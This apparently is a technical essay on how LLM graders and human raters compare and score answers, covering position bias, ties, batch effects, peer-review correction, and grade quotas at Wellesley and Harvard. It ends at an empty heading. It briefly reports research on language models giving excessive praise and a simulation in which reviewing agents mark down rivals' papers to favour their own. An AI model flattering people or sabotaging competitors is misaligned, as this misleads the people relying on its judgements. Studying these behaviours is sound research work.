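*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had models judge each of 1,120 pairs in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent in 25.3 per cent of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4 per cent for a small Qwen3 model and 76.2 per cent for Llama 3 8B. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, eight graders were inconsistent in 31.4 per cent of cases on average, and the most consistent grader in 24.4 per cent.

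Whether the bias favours the first or second text depends on the grader and the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries when their order was reversed, and in 794 of those pairs it chose whichever summary came second. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), when GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts conflicted, it had chosen the first text in 97 per cent of cases when comparing readability, but in only 3 per cent when comparing student essays. A correction measured on one task could therefore increase the bias on another.

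The standard remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends declaring a tie, or asking a person, if the verdict changes. Suppose *b* and p are both 1 and one answer is a point better. It wins 88 per cent of the time when shown first and 50 per cent when shown second. Judging both orders then gives these results:

- the better answer wins twice in 44 per cent of cases
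- the worse answer wins twice in 6 per cent
- the verdicts conflict in 50 per cent

When each pair is judged in both orders and conflicting verdicts count as ties, the remaining verdicts are right 88 per cent of the time, but half the pairs end in a tie and the number of model calls doubles. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found a similar pattern in judgements of search results, where between 24 and 45 per cent of comparisons became ties and the best grader was right in up to 93 per cent of the rest. Averaging the grader's probabilities over both orders, as Xu and colleagues do, takes the same number of calls but keeps more information than declaring a tie. Judging only some pairs twice may reduce the number of calls. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tries to predict from a model's internal activations, after a single comparison, whether swapping the answers would change the verdict.

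Order effects usually do less harm than the overall rates suggest, because they mostly affect answers close in quality. Brocai and Becker compared graders' verdicts on 200 school texts with a ranking based on teachers' comparisons.

| Grader | Same verdict in both orders, closest quarter of pairs | Same verdict in both orders, furthest quarter | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |
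| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |

Gemma 3 4B was very inconsistent but ranked the texts almost as well as GPT-5.4 nano. Across six graders and two sets of texts, the quality of the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the pairs furthest apart, but only 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. However, a developer who wants to separate two nearly equal models can't ignore the close pairs.

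Absolute scores can also depend on order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing the order of the options in a scoring rubric can alter which answer ranks first. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased grader, the top answer changed in 21 to 38 per cent of cases.

### The tie option

A tie option lets the grader avoid a random choice between equal answers. The Bradley–Terry model needs an extra constant to handle ties. In a 1967 version by P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper, which *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) cites, the chance of an outright win is

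chance that A beats B = u_A / (u_A + θ × u_B)

where θ is 1 if the grader never ties and higher if it ties often. With θ at 1.5 and the earlier values of 4 for A and 2 for B, A wins 57 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent, and the other 18 per cent are ties.

Model graders seldom choose a tie unprompted, so Zhao and colleagues tried increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. The strictest required a tie unless the answers differed in correctness. This removed the bias toward worse answers with citations, but it also hid real differences. In 100 test pairs, both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out or weakened a step in the reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. Under the strictest instructions, GPT-5.5 chose it only 2 per cent of the time, Claude 11 per cent and DeepSeek 15 per cent. Nearly all the other verdicts were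 ties.

Graders under strict instructions still recognised clearly wrong answers in at least 93 per cent of cases, so a test with only obvious errors would have missed the problem. Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost differences by having a model remove the citations and list the content of each answer before the comparison. The three graders then chose the complete answer 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but the method cost more than five times as much. The model also recorded missing support in its list, so it had already done part of the judging.

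### Circular preferences

A grader may prefer A to B and B to C but prefer C to A. No set of absolute scores can contain such a circle. If three answers were equally good and the grader chose at random within each pair, a circle would appear 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular.

Xu and colleagues found inconsistent preferences of this kind in 4.0 per cent of cases when GPT-4 Turbo compared three models of clearly different ability, and in 8.5 per cent when the three were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21 to 23 per cent in every condition, close to random. Xu and colleagues suggest that it couldn't tell the answers apart, and show that order effects add to the inconsistency. Tripathi and colleagues found rates of 10.8 per cent for the Llama 3 8B grader and 7.6 per cent for the 70B.

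The definition affects these rates. Brocai and Becker treated conflicting verdicts as ties and found no full circles for any grader. However, in between 4 and 29 per cent of all sets of three, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. Such verdicts can be reasonable. A grader that can't see differences of less than half a point will produce this pattern for answers that deserve 8.0, 7.6 and 7.2. Wang and colleagues also attribute inconsistent preferences to ambiguous ties, and use the grader's probabilities to resolve them.

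Changing the prompt has done little to prevent circular verdicts, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, according to *ELSPR* (2025). Fitting one strength score per item removes the circles from the final ranking, because scores always have an order, but it does not make the underlying verdicts consistent. This method works best when each item is compared with many others. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with one another instead of comparing each with a single baseline, which raised the rank correlation with a leaderboard of human votes from 0.950 to 0.964.

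### The number of pairs

A batch of n answers has n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so a batch of 100 has 4,950 and a batch of 1,000 has 499,500. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, while absolute scoring needs only one call per answer.

Repeating each judgement adds to the number of calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of similar quality 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6 per cent of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair, because of both chance and order effects. A majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the result of all 50 with 95 per cent probability. At that rate, judging every pair among 100 answers would take more than 54,000 calls.

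Developers can judge a sample of the pairs instead of all of them. Sun, Shen and Ton report that the minimum number of random comparisons needed for good estimates grows in proportion to n × log n, where n is the number of items being compared. This is much slower than the number of pairs grows. Xu and colleagues instead choose each opponent based on the results so far. A new model is first compared with one near the middle of the ranking, then with a stronger or weaker one depending on the outcome. Placing it among 20 models takes about five comparisons instead of 20.

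Choosing opponents this way saves calls, but it concentrates the comparisons on items of similar strength, where order effects are worst. The sample must also connect all the items through a chain of comparisons. If half the answers are never compared with the other half, even indirectly, each group's strengths include their own arbitrary constant, so they can't be used to tell which group is better.

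## Ranking and scoring several items together

Pairwise comparison takes many judgements when the batch is large. A grader who sees several answers at once can compare many pairs in one judgement. But one misreading can then spoil many comparisons, and an answer's result may depend on which other answers are in the group.

### Four procedures on five answers

Suppose five answers deserve 8, 6, 6, 5 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the pass mark is 7. The lenient grader from the first section, who adds 2 points to every score, judges them in four ways. To assign percentiles, the grader compares each answer with 100 earlier ones and judges those just as leniently.

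| Procedure | A (deserves 8) | B (deserves 6) | C (deserves 6) | D (deserves 5) | E (deserves 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced ranking | 1st | 2nd or 3rd | 2nd or 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| Best and worst only | Best | – | – | – | Worst |
| Percentile in a reference group | 90 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Scores given together | 10 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The forced ranking is correct except that chance decides the order of B and C.

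Choosing only the best and the worst takes less effort and still settles seven of the ten pairs. A beats the other four answers and E loses to the other four, which makes seven pairs because A against E counts once. The three pairs among B, C and D stay open. With groups of four, the choice settles five of six pairs, and *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) calls this a reliable group size. To get a score for each item, the grader judges many overlapping groups:

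score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

Five answers can form five different groups of four. If the grader judges all five groups, A scores 1, D scores −0.25 and E scores −1. One of B and C scores 0.25 and the other 0, because the grader has to choose between them only in the group without A. With more rounds, the grader would choose each about half the time and their scores would converge.

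*Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a study of excessive praise by language models, used this method. Annotators made 718 judgements, each time picking the most and least intense praise from four sentences. The paper cites earlier evidence that the method gives more consistent results than direct scoring.

In the relative percentile method, the rater estimates what percentage of a comparison group is below the person or item being rated. This estimate can support a pass mark if somebody has already established how many of the reference answers are good enough. If 70 of the 100 earlier answers are below 7, only A passes. *RankBuffer* (2026) tests a similar training method, in which a model grader compares each new answer with seven fixed answers to the same question. An answer that beats five of them is ahead of 71 per cent of the group.

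A ranking removes leniency more reliably than a percentile does, because a grader with only a vague idea of the reference group can put all five answers above the 70th percentile.

Scores given together are still absolute scores. The grader can see that A is better than B, but the format doesn't remove the 2 extra points, so four answers pass when only one should.

### Ten comparisons from one ranking

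A ranking of K items gives K × (K − 1) / 2 pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of five gives ten. OpenAI reported in 2022 that its annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking.

Ranking five items produces ten pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent. If a grader misreads the worst item and ranks it first, that one mistake makes four comparisons wrong. Ten separate verdicts could come out in 1,024 ways, while a ranking allows only 120, because it can't put A above B, B above C and C above A.

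A ranking of five is closer to four choices than to ten. The grader picks the best of five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on. Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, describe rankings this way with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. With the values of 4, 2 and 1 for three answers in the previous section, the chance of ranking them correctly is

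4/7 × 2/3 = 38 per cent

Treating comparisons from the same ranking as separate evidence makes results look more certain than they are. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports that the longer answer won 53.7 per cent of 149,290 comparisons. Those comparisons came from 15,000 rankings of five answers, and a margin of error should account for this grouping. Similarly, InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled the comparisons together as separate training examples, so OpenAI processed all the comparisons from each prompt together.

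### The cost of banning ties

Some ranking instructions forbid ties. The batch-ranking prompt in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tells the grader not to give two answers the same score, and software then turns the scores into a ranking.

For the five answers above, the ban adds one random comparison, B against C. It adds more when more of the answers are equally good. If all five were equal, all ten comparisons would be random. A developer who samples nine answers from the same model may get many near-ties among the 36 pairs.

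The noise can also produce large differences in reward. *RankBuffer* converts ranks into evenly spaced rewards between −1 and 1, so five ranked answers get 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. If this conversion were applied to a forced ranking, B and C would get rewards 0.5 apart, the same gap as between A and whichever of them came second. For rankings built from pairwise wins, *RankBuffer* lets tied answers share a rank, which would give B and C 0.5 each.

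Ranking the same answers twice, in a different order each time, can reveal noise in the ranking. Two random rankings of five equal answers agree on only five of the ten pairs on average. A developer can treat the pairs that swap as ties, but this doubles the amount of grading. A tie option needs only one ranking, but a grader may use it to avoid real distinctions, as the strict instructions in the previous section showed.

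### Evidence from staff appraisal

Appraisal research generally favours comparing employees with one another. In 1986 Robert Heneman combined 23 studies of how well supervisors' ratings matched results-oriented measures of performance. After statistical corrections, the average correlation was higher for comparative ratings than for absolute ones, and higher for scores made up of several ratings than for a single overall rating. These two differences did not explain all the variation in the correlations, so other features of the studies probably mattered too.

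*Differences in Accuracy of Absolute and Comparative Performance-Appraisal Methods* (Wagner and Goffin, 1997) compares the two formats more directly, through an experiment. Eighty people watched videotapes of four lecturers and rated them a day later, using both absolute and comparative formats. The raters were psychology undergraduates, according to *Accuracy measures of absolute and relative performance appraisal methods* (Wagner, 1995), a thesis that appears to describe the same experiment. The experiment measured four kinds of accuracy.

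| Kind of accuracy | What the ratings get right | More accurate format |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The average level of all the ratings | Neither |
| Differential elevation | Which lecturers are better overall | Neither |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which skills are stronger across all the lecturers | Comparative |
| Differential accuracy | Which lecturer is strong at which skill | Comparative |

Comparison did not improve elevation, which concerns placement, or differential elevation, which concerns putting people in the right overall order. It did help raters see each lecturer's particular strengths, which matters more for feedback than for choosing whom to promote. Broad items gave more accurate results for elevation and differential elevation, while items about specific behaviour did so for the other two kinds of accuracy.

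Goffin, Johnston and colleagues (2009), in *Taking Advantage of Social Comparisons in Performance Appraisal*, tested the relative percentile method on 170 managers who took part in an assessment centre, a programme of exercises in which assessors judge candidates. Percentile and absolute ratings together predicted the centre's results better than absolute ratings alone. This is evidence that percentile ratings order people more accurately, although the centre's results depended partly on human judgement, unlike the measures in Heneman's studies.

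In 2011, *Is It All Relative?* reviewed research on job performance, attitudes and personality and concluded that comparative ratings were more valid in all three fields. Richard Goffin co-wrote this review and the 1997 and 2009 studies, so Heneman's is the only one of the four he didn't work on.

The advantage may come from the extra thought that comparison requires. Carver, Goffin and Factor (2019), in *Relative and Absolute Self-Ratings of Work Performance*, asked people to describe how they had rated their own work. Participants made a single judgement for absolute ratings, but for comparative ratings they first evaluated their performance and then compared it with a reference group.

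### Objections to comparative ratings

People tend to consider comparative ratings less fair than absolute ones. *Absolute vs Relative Performance Rating Formats* (Roch and colleagues, 2007) reports this result from two studies, in which 208 and 393 people judged common formats. Perceived fairness also varied among the comparative formats. A format that seems unfair is a serious problem for an employer, since an employee can do good work and still rank last. Fairness to the person being rated also matters for conference papers, but it isn't a concern when rating chatbot answers.

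Comparisons can also be less useful to the person being judged. An employee who learns that 70 per cent of colleagues did worse still doesn't know what to improve. Goffin and Jelley (2001) acknowledge this drawback of broad comparative ratings in *Can Performance-Feedback Accuracy Be Improved?*, although they consider such ratings potentially the most accurate.

Percentiles may be hard to estimate. In *Investigating Relative and Absolute Methods of Measuring HEXACO Personality* (2019), Dunlop, Holtrop and colleagues had 142 pairs of people who knew each other well rate their own and each other's personality. If the participants were typical of the comparison group, accurate percentiles would be spread evenly, with a tenth of people in each tenth of the scale. Most of the ratings formed a bell curve instead. This compression shows that a comparative format prevents bunching only if it forces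 raters to separate the items.

The percentile ratings were also generally less reliable than ratings on an ordinary scale. The format may not explain the whole difference, because the percentile form had 25 items and the ordinary questionnaire had 100, and longer questionnaires tend to be more reliable.

### Model graders that rank a list

Ranking a group can be nearly as accurate as comparing two items at a time. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two model graders, Flash-Lite and Flash, on descriptions of situations in a multi-step task. The reward that actually followed each situation determined the correct order, without human judgement. The table shows how often each format put a pair in the right order, counting ties as half right.

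| Grader | Score each item | Rank the group | Compare two | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Ties explain much of the difference. Among pairs with different scores, Flash-Lite was right about 63 per cent of the time and Flash about 61 per cent. Flash was better than Flash-Lite at ranking but worse at scoring, because it created many ties by giving 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0. Its rankings tied only 2.7 per cent of pairs. But every format did little better than chance when two situations led to almost the same reward, so the rankings replaced some of those ties with noise.

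The order of a list can affect how a grader ranks it. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) first had a model rank five texts at once by qualities such as humour. The model ranked the first text lowest disproportionately often, even though the order was random. They then switched to comparing texts in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders.

The effect of position can be small. The 15,000 rankings in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* also covered five answers each, so if position had no effect, each place in the list should have held the winner about 20 per cent of the time. The figures ranged from 17.9 to 22.4 per cent, and the correlation between an answer's place and its final rank was only 0.047.

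Such averages can miss instability in individual rankings. If shuffling the list changes the winner but every position still wins equally often, the averages look perfect. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found that the consistency of a model's preferences when ranking recommendations could diverge both from how evenly it treated each position and from how good its recommendations were.

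Shuffling matters even more when a developer keeps only the items above a cut-off. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) compared five versions of a model that scores search results. Their ranking quality differed by at most 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the same results were reshuffled, the sets that passed the cut-off overlapped by 0.656 for one version and 0.835 for another.

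### Scores that depend on the rest of the batch

Developers often put many items in one prompt to save money, even when they want an independent score for each. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether the other items affect the result. Five small open models graded 2,000 social-media comments for harm and 2,000 short student answers for correctness, first one at a time and then in random batches of 25. For each task, a fixed cutoff on the scale determined whether an item counted as harmful or correct.

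Assigning the same items to new random batches changed 11 to 22 per cent of these decisions. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4 per cent. One student's correct answer was marked correct on its own and in one batch, but only partly correct in two others. Four larger models were steadier, but new batches still changed 6 to 15 per cent of their decisions.

The table shows how four of the small models graded comments for harm. Ordering accuracy is the chance that a model scores a harmful comment above a harmless one, with ties counting as half. It hardly changed, so a developer who checked only ordering accuracy would miss the problem.

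| Grader | Ordering accuracy, alone | Ordering accuracy, in batches | Flagged as harmful, alone | Flagged as harmful, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 0.827 | 0.835 | 49% | 31% |
| Granite | 0.824 | 0.834 | 59% | 43% |
| GLM-4 | 0.805 | 0.772 | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.781 | 0.777 | 58% | 60% |

Gemma-4 ordered the comments slightly better in batches than one at a time, but flagged far fewer of them. GLM-4 flagged the same share either way, but regrouping the comments into new batches changed 16.2 per cent of its decisions on individual comments.

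Small changes in scores can change many decisions because many items are close to the cut-off. In the statistical model Xie and Alanwar use, a batch effect that accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in scores changes 4.5 per cent of decisions when the cut-off is at the median. For star ratings of reviews, where the right answer was usually clear, new batches changed less than 4 per cent of decisions.

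The order of the other items and the item's own place in the batch caused most of the change. Grading a batch in nine different orders and taking a majority vote therefore helps, but it left 52 to 60 per cent of the changed decisions in place. Reordering can't remove the part of the effect that comes from which items are in the batch. Even a majority vote over 15 different batches disagreed with one-at-a-time grading on 8.4 to 17.8 per cent of decisions.

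Xie and Alanwar also edited batches partway through grading. Changing the model's earlier verdicts or the texts of the other items affected later decisions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a related problem in a method that looks for the first wrong step in several solutions at once. The method could strongly favour giving every solution the same label, wherever the errors were.

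The larger models ordered harmful comments slightly better in batches, because they gave many comments the same level when grading them one at a time. Xie and Alanwar recommend batches only for clear cases. For ambiguous ones, they suggest grading one item per prompt and having the system store the shared instructions, which keeps most of the savings from batching.

### Using rankings to correct or direct peer review

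A reviewer's general leniency doesn't affect how they rank papers, so rankings can help correct the scores. Wang and Shi propose combining reviewers' rankings of the few papers each one reviewed into one overall ranking, then changing the average scores as little as possible to match that ranking.

Suppose a lenient reviewer gives a weaker paper a 7 and an accurate reviewer gives a better paper a 6, but the overall ranking puts the better paper first. The smallest change that removes the conflict is to give both papers 6.5. Because the ranking may be wrong, Wang and Shi average these adjusted scores with the originals, which gives the weaker paper 6.75 and the better one 6.25. The weaker paper still scores higher, but by half a point instead of one.

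They tested the method on 6,538 simulated papers, modelled on submissions to a machine-learning conference in 2023.

| Simulated reviewers | Typical error, average scores | Typical error, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points too lenient or harsh | 0.850 | 0.752 |
| Up to 3 points too lenient or harsh | 1.077 | 0.888 |
| No leniency or harshness | 0.589 | 0.614 |

The correction helped when reviewers differed in leniency and did slight harm when they didn't. The simulation probably overstates the method's benefit, because it based each reviewer's ranking on the papers' true quality, separately from the errors in that reviewer's scores. A real reviewer who misunderstands a paper will score and rank it wrongly. Small sets also limit the method. About 1,000 of the simulated papers came first in every set they were in, so the rankings couldn't separate them, and Wang and Shi had to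 use their average scores instead.

In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) propose using a model's ranking only to decide which papers get an extra human review. An extra review is most likely to matter for a paper near the line between acceptance and rejection. They had GPT-5-mini make 20,000 pairwise comparisons among 1,000 papers from ICLR 2025, at a cost of about $120, and selected the 30 per cent of papers closest to the line in the resulting ranking. Of these, 41 per cent were also borderline according to the human decisions and scores, compared with 30 per cent for a random selection.

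For a conference with 30,000 papers and 9,000 spare reviews, this would send about 990 more reviews to borderline papers than random assignment would. To estimate their value, Epstein and colleagues removed one review at a time from papers that had at least four. This changed the predicted decision 2.4 percentage points more often for borderline papers than for others. That implies about 24 better decisions, assuming each additional change is an improvement, which may not hold. The uncertainty in the 2.4-point difference alone gives a range of about 3 to 45.

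## Quotas and forced distributions

A quota fixes how many answers get the top grade and leaves the grader to decide only which ones. This removes leniency without anyone having to measure it, but the result is right only if that many answers deserve the grade. In a small batch, the number that deserve it often differs from the quota.

### How a quota divides a batch

A full ranking of ten answers orders all 45 pairs. A quota of two top grades orders only the 16 pairs that contain one top-graded answer and one lower-graded answer, and leaves the other 29 tied. The grader can therefore ignore small differences, except between answers close to the cutoff.

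A quota for every grade comes closer to a ranking. In Q methodology, a technique from 1935 for studying opinions, people sort statements into columns that each hold a fixed number. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) analyses nine people's sorts of 33 statements into nine columns, with two statements at each end and five in each of the three middle columns. This pattern orders 478 of the 528 pairs of statements. It also gives all nine people the same average and the same spread, whatever their *a* and *b*. Averaging their placements would break the pattern, because statements that people disagree about end up near the middle. The standard procedure therefore sorts the averaged scores into the columns again.

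A cap is looser, since it sets only a maximum. The severe grader from the first section passes none of the four answers. A cap of one pass wouldn't change that, but a quota of exactly one would make the grader pass the answer that deserves 8. A limit on the average is looser still, because a grader can meet it by giving every answer the same middling score, so the scores can stay as compressed as before.

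Quotas and forced distributions do not improve the grader's ordering. In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested how much its decisions would change under an independent committee. According to *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), 23 per cent of decisions changed, and about half of the accepted list was different. The paper's own simulation of peer review accepts exactly the top 27 per cent of papers in each research area, yet 48 per cent of its accepted list changes between committees, compared with 73 per cent if both committees chose at random.

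### The small-batch problem

Suppose 20 per cent of a large pool of answers deserve the top grade. A developer draws batches of 10 at random and requires the grader to give two top grades in each. The figures in the table apply if the grader ranks the answers perfectly.

| Deserving answers in the batch | Share of batches | Result of the quota |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | Two undeserved top grades |
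| 1 | 27% | One undeserved top grade |
| 2 | 30% | No error |
| 3 | 20% | One deserving answer misses out |
| 4 or more | 12% | Two or more deserving answers miss out |

The quota for top grades matches the number of deserving answers in only 30 per cent of batches. It is too high in 38 per cent and too low in 32 per cent. The gap averages 0.97 answers, or about 10 per cent of the batch. As a result, about 24 per cent of top grades go to answers that don't deserve them, and the same share of deserving answers don't get a top grade.

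Larger batches reduce the problem. With a quota of 20 top grades in a batch of 100, the average gap between the quota and the number of deserving answers is about 3 per cent of the batch, and about 8 per cent of the top grades go to answers that don't deserve them. A cap of two top grades in a batch of 10 avoids undeserved grades, because an accurate grader can give fewer than two, but some deserving answers still don't get a top grade in 32 per cent of batches.

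These figures depend on drawing answers at random. Nine answers to the same question may all be correct if it is easy, or all wrong if it is hard. Collecting more answers to that question would not bring the share of good ones closer to 20 per cent.

Whether a quota for each grader is worth these errors depends on how much the graders differ. Sunkavalli estimated that differences in severity between models accounted for 16.7 per cent of the variation in scores for the Brazilian essays, and disagreement between models about particular essays for about another 14 per cent. If each model had graded a large random batch, a quota could have removed most of the effect of severity, but not the disagreement.

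In Lyu and Thompson's audit of workplace responses, the share that graders accepted ranged from 3 to 98 per cent. A gap of 3 per cent in batches of 100 is small next to that range, provided that the developer knows the right share. With batches of 10 and graders of similar leniency, the quota could easily do more harm than the leniency. If one grader scores the whole pool, the developer can avoid most of the problem by applying the quota to the pool instead of each batch.

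### How workers and raters react

Employers use forced distributions partly to make people work harder. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013) tested this in an experiment where people did real tasks and a supervisor's ratings determined their bonuses. Some supervisors could rate as they liked, while others had to give different grades. Productivity was 6 to 12 per cent higher under the forced distribution. The effect was less clear when participants had already worked under free ratings.

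The forced distribution did harm when workers had a simple way to sabotage each other. Under a quota, one worker's bad result frees a good grade for somebody else, so workers have more to gain from sabotage than when everyone can earn the top grade. Peer review has a similar weakness if authors review their competitors. *When Reviews Gate Access* simulates a system in which every agent is both an author and a reviewer in the same area. Each area accepts a fixed share of papers, so an agent can improve its own paper's chances by marking down a rival's.

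Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021) knew of no other study that compared a forced distribution with a spread that supervisors chose freely. A 2010 version of the Berger paper reports that workers also produced more after supervisors chose to differentiate between them. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the differentiation itself and not from supervisors being forced to differentiate.

The experiment measured how much people produced but not whether their ratings were accurate. Its productivity gain doesn't apply to annotation, because a quota on annotators can't improve an answer a chatbot has already written.

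In two experiments, reported in *Rater Reactions to Forced Distribution Rating Systems*, Bull, Schleicher and Green (2008) found that raters considered a forced distribution harder to use and less fair than a traditional scale. Raters reported more difficulty and less fairness when the ratings served an administrative purpose or when the people they rated performed at similar levels. These reactions affected how confident raters felt about giving feedback and about using the system again. Annotators who rate several nearly equal answers from one model are likely to have the same difficulty.

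### Wellesley's limit on average grades

Since autumn 2004, Wellesley College has had a policy that the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least 10 students should not exceed 3.33, a B+. A teacher with an unusually strong class can explain a higher average in a letter to the administration.

The rule required changes only in departments that had been grading above the limit. In *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014) therefore estimated the rule's effects by comparing changes in outcomes in those departments with changes in the others, which were mostly sciences and economics. They used more than 104,000 grades from 1998 to 2008.

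| Outcome in departments that had to lower grades | Estimated effect of the limit |
|---|---|
| Average grade | Down 0.17 points, about a sixth of a letter grade |
| Chance of a straight A | Down 14 percentage points, from about 29% |
| Chance of any B grade | Up 17 percentage points |
| Chance of a C− or lower | Almost no change |
| Enrolment in the affected courses | Down about 19% |
| Students choosing the department as their major | Down about 30% |
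| Students who "strongly recommend" the teacher | Down 5 percentage points, from 61% |

Before the rule, grades in these departments averaged 0.34 points higher than in the others, so the limit closed about half the gap. Teachers complied by moving many students from A's to B's, which reduced compression at the top of the scale. They could instead have given everyone a B+, or failed a few students to protect the A's of the rest. From spring 2006, however, average grades in these departments again slightly exceeded the limit.

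Grades fell by 0.36 points for Black students and by 0.30 for students with the lowest verbal test scores, about twice the average drop. Butcher and colleagues point out that grade compression may have hidden existing differences. If every student gets at least an A−, the weakest students' grades can fall the most when lower grades return. Butcher and colleagues also acknowledge that pressure over grades may have made some students perform worse. Grades alone can't show whether the new ordering of students better reflects their learning or is a product of the policy.

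The study had no separate measure of how well students had learnt the material, so it can't show whether the new grades ranked them more accurately. It gives much stronger evidence about incentives. Students took fewer courses in the affected departments and rated the teachers lower. Enrolment in advanced courses, which the limit didn't cover, did not change significantly, so a general loss of interest in these subjects is an unlikely explanation.

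### Harvard's cap on A's

In May 2026, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted 458 to 201 to cap A's in undergraduate courses from autumn 2027. According to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, a teacher may give A's to 20 per cent of the students in a course plus four more. The cap does not apply to A-minuses. Courses can opt out by grading students only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

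The faculty acted after two decades of rising grades. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* reports that A's rose from 24 per cent of undergraduate letter grades in 2005 to 60 per cent in 2025. The median grade average at graduation rose from 3.56 to 3.83 in 15 years, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Harvard's student handbook reserves the A for "extraordinary distinction", which is hard to reconcile with giving it to most work. Students may also have improved, so the figures don't show how much of the rise was leniency.

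The four extra A's make the cap much looser in small classes.

| Students in the course | A's allowed | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 50 | 14 | 28% |
| 150 | 34 | 23% |

This largely solves the small-batch problem for classes that resemble random draws of students. If one student in five deserved an A, a class of 10 would have more than six deserving students less than once in 1,000 times. But a lenient teacher of a small seminar can still give most of the class an A. Supporters expect the share of A's across the college to fall to about one-third, not to 20 per cent.

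The four extra A's don't help much when a course selects its students. The editorial board of Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, argues in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) that Harvard has confused a common grading standard with a common grading distribution. Mathematics 55 takes only students with substantial preparation, and the Harvard-Radcliffe Orchestra chooses its members by audition. An orchestra of 100 could give 24 A's, however well the other 76 played. The board would prefer demanding standards suited to each subject, with no limit on how many students can meet them.

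Supporters such as Stuart Shieber, who chaired the committee behind the proposal, reply that grade inflation is a collective-action problem that everyone saw but no single faculty member could fix. Wellesley's results support this, since the departments that graded more strictly lost students and got worse evaluations. Butcher told Wellesley Magazine, in *Anti-grade-inflation policies come of age*, that grade inflation is therefore unlikely to correct itself. Releasing more information about grades may not be enough either. Cornell University began publishing each course's median grade in 1996, and grades then rose faster because more students chose lenient courses.

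This is a good argument for a common rule, but it doesn't show that every course needs the same share of A's. Wellesley's teachers also follow a common rule, but they can ask for an exception when a class is unusually strong. At Harvard, the only alternative is to give up letter grades.

The cap may also change what teachers measure. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) reports that all but two of 152 courses in theatre, music and visual arts would have exceeded the cap in 2024–25. One acting teacher now gives more weight to weekly writing assignments, attendance and punctuality, which make a B easier to justify to a student. But that teacher worries about having to give a B to the best performer in the class. If the easily counted criteria have little to do with acting, the cap will improve where grades fall on the scale but make them rank students less accurately.

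In *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (2026), Susanna Rinard, a professor of philosophy, describes a plan for a large course that is meant to avoid this. Written exams with a fixed standard decide whether a student's grade is in the A range. Very difficult multiple-choice exams then decide which of those students get an A and which get an A-minus. Everyone who masters the material can get at least an A-minus, and helping a friend prepare for the written exams doesn't lower a student's own grade on them.

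The plan also limits the incentive for sabotage, which worries many Harvard students. Yu (2026), in *Fewer A's Shouldn't Mean Fewer Friends*, mentions fears that students will give each other wrong answers, but argues that they will still have to cooperate because many assignments are too hard to do alone. The effect on cooperation is not yet known because the cap has not taken effect. Harvard will review it after three years.

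Developers could use Rinard's design for AI outputs. Graders would use an absolute score to decide whether each answer passes, then compare the passing answers to choose which get the limited number of top grades. A batch of bad answers would then get no top grades, while every answer in a good batch would pass.

### Quotas for annotators

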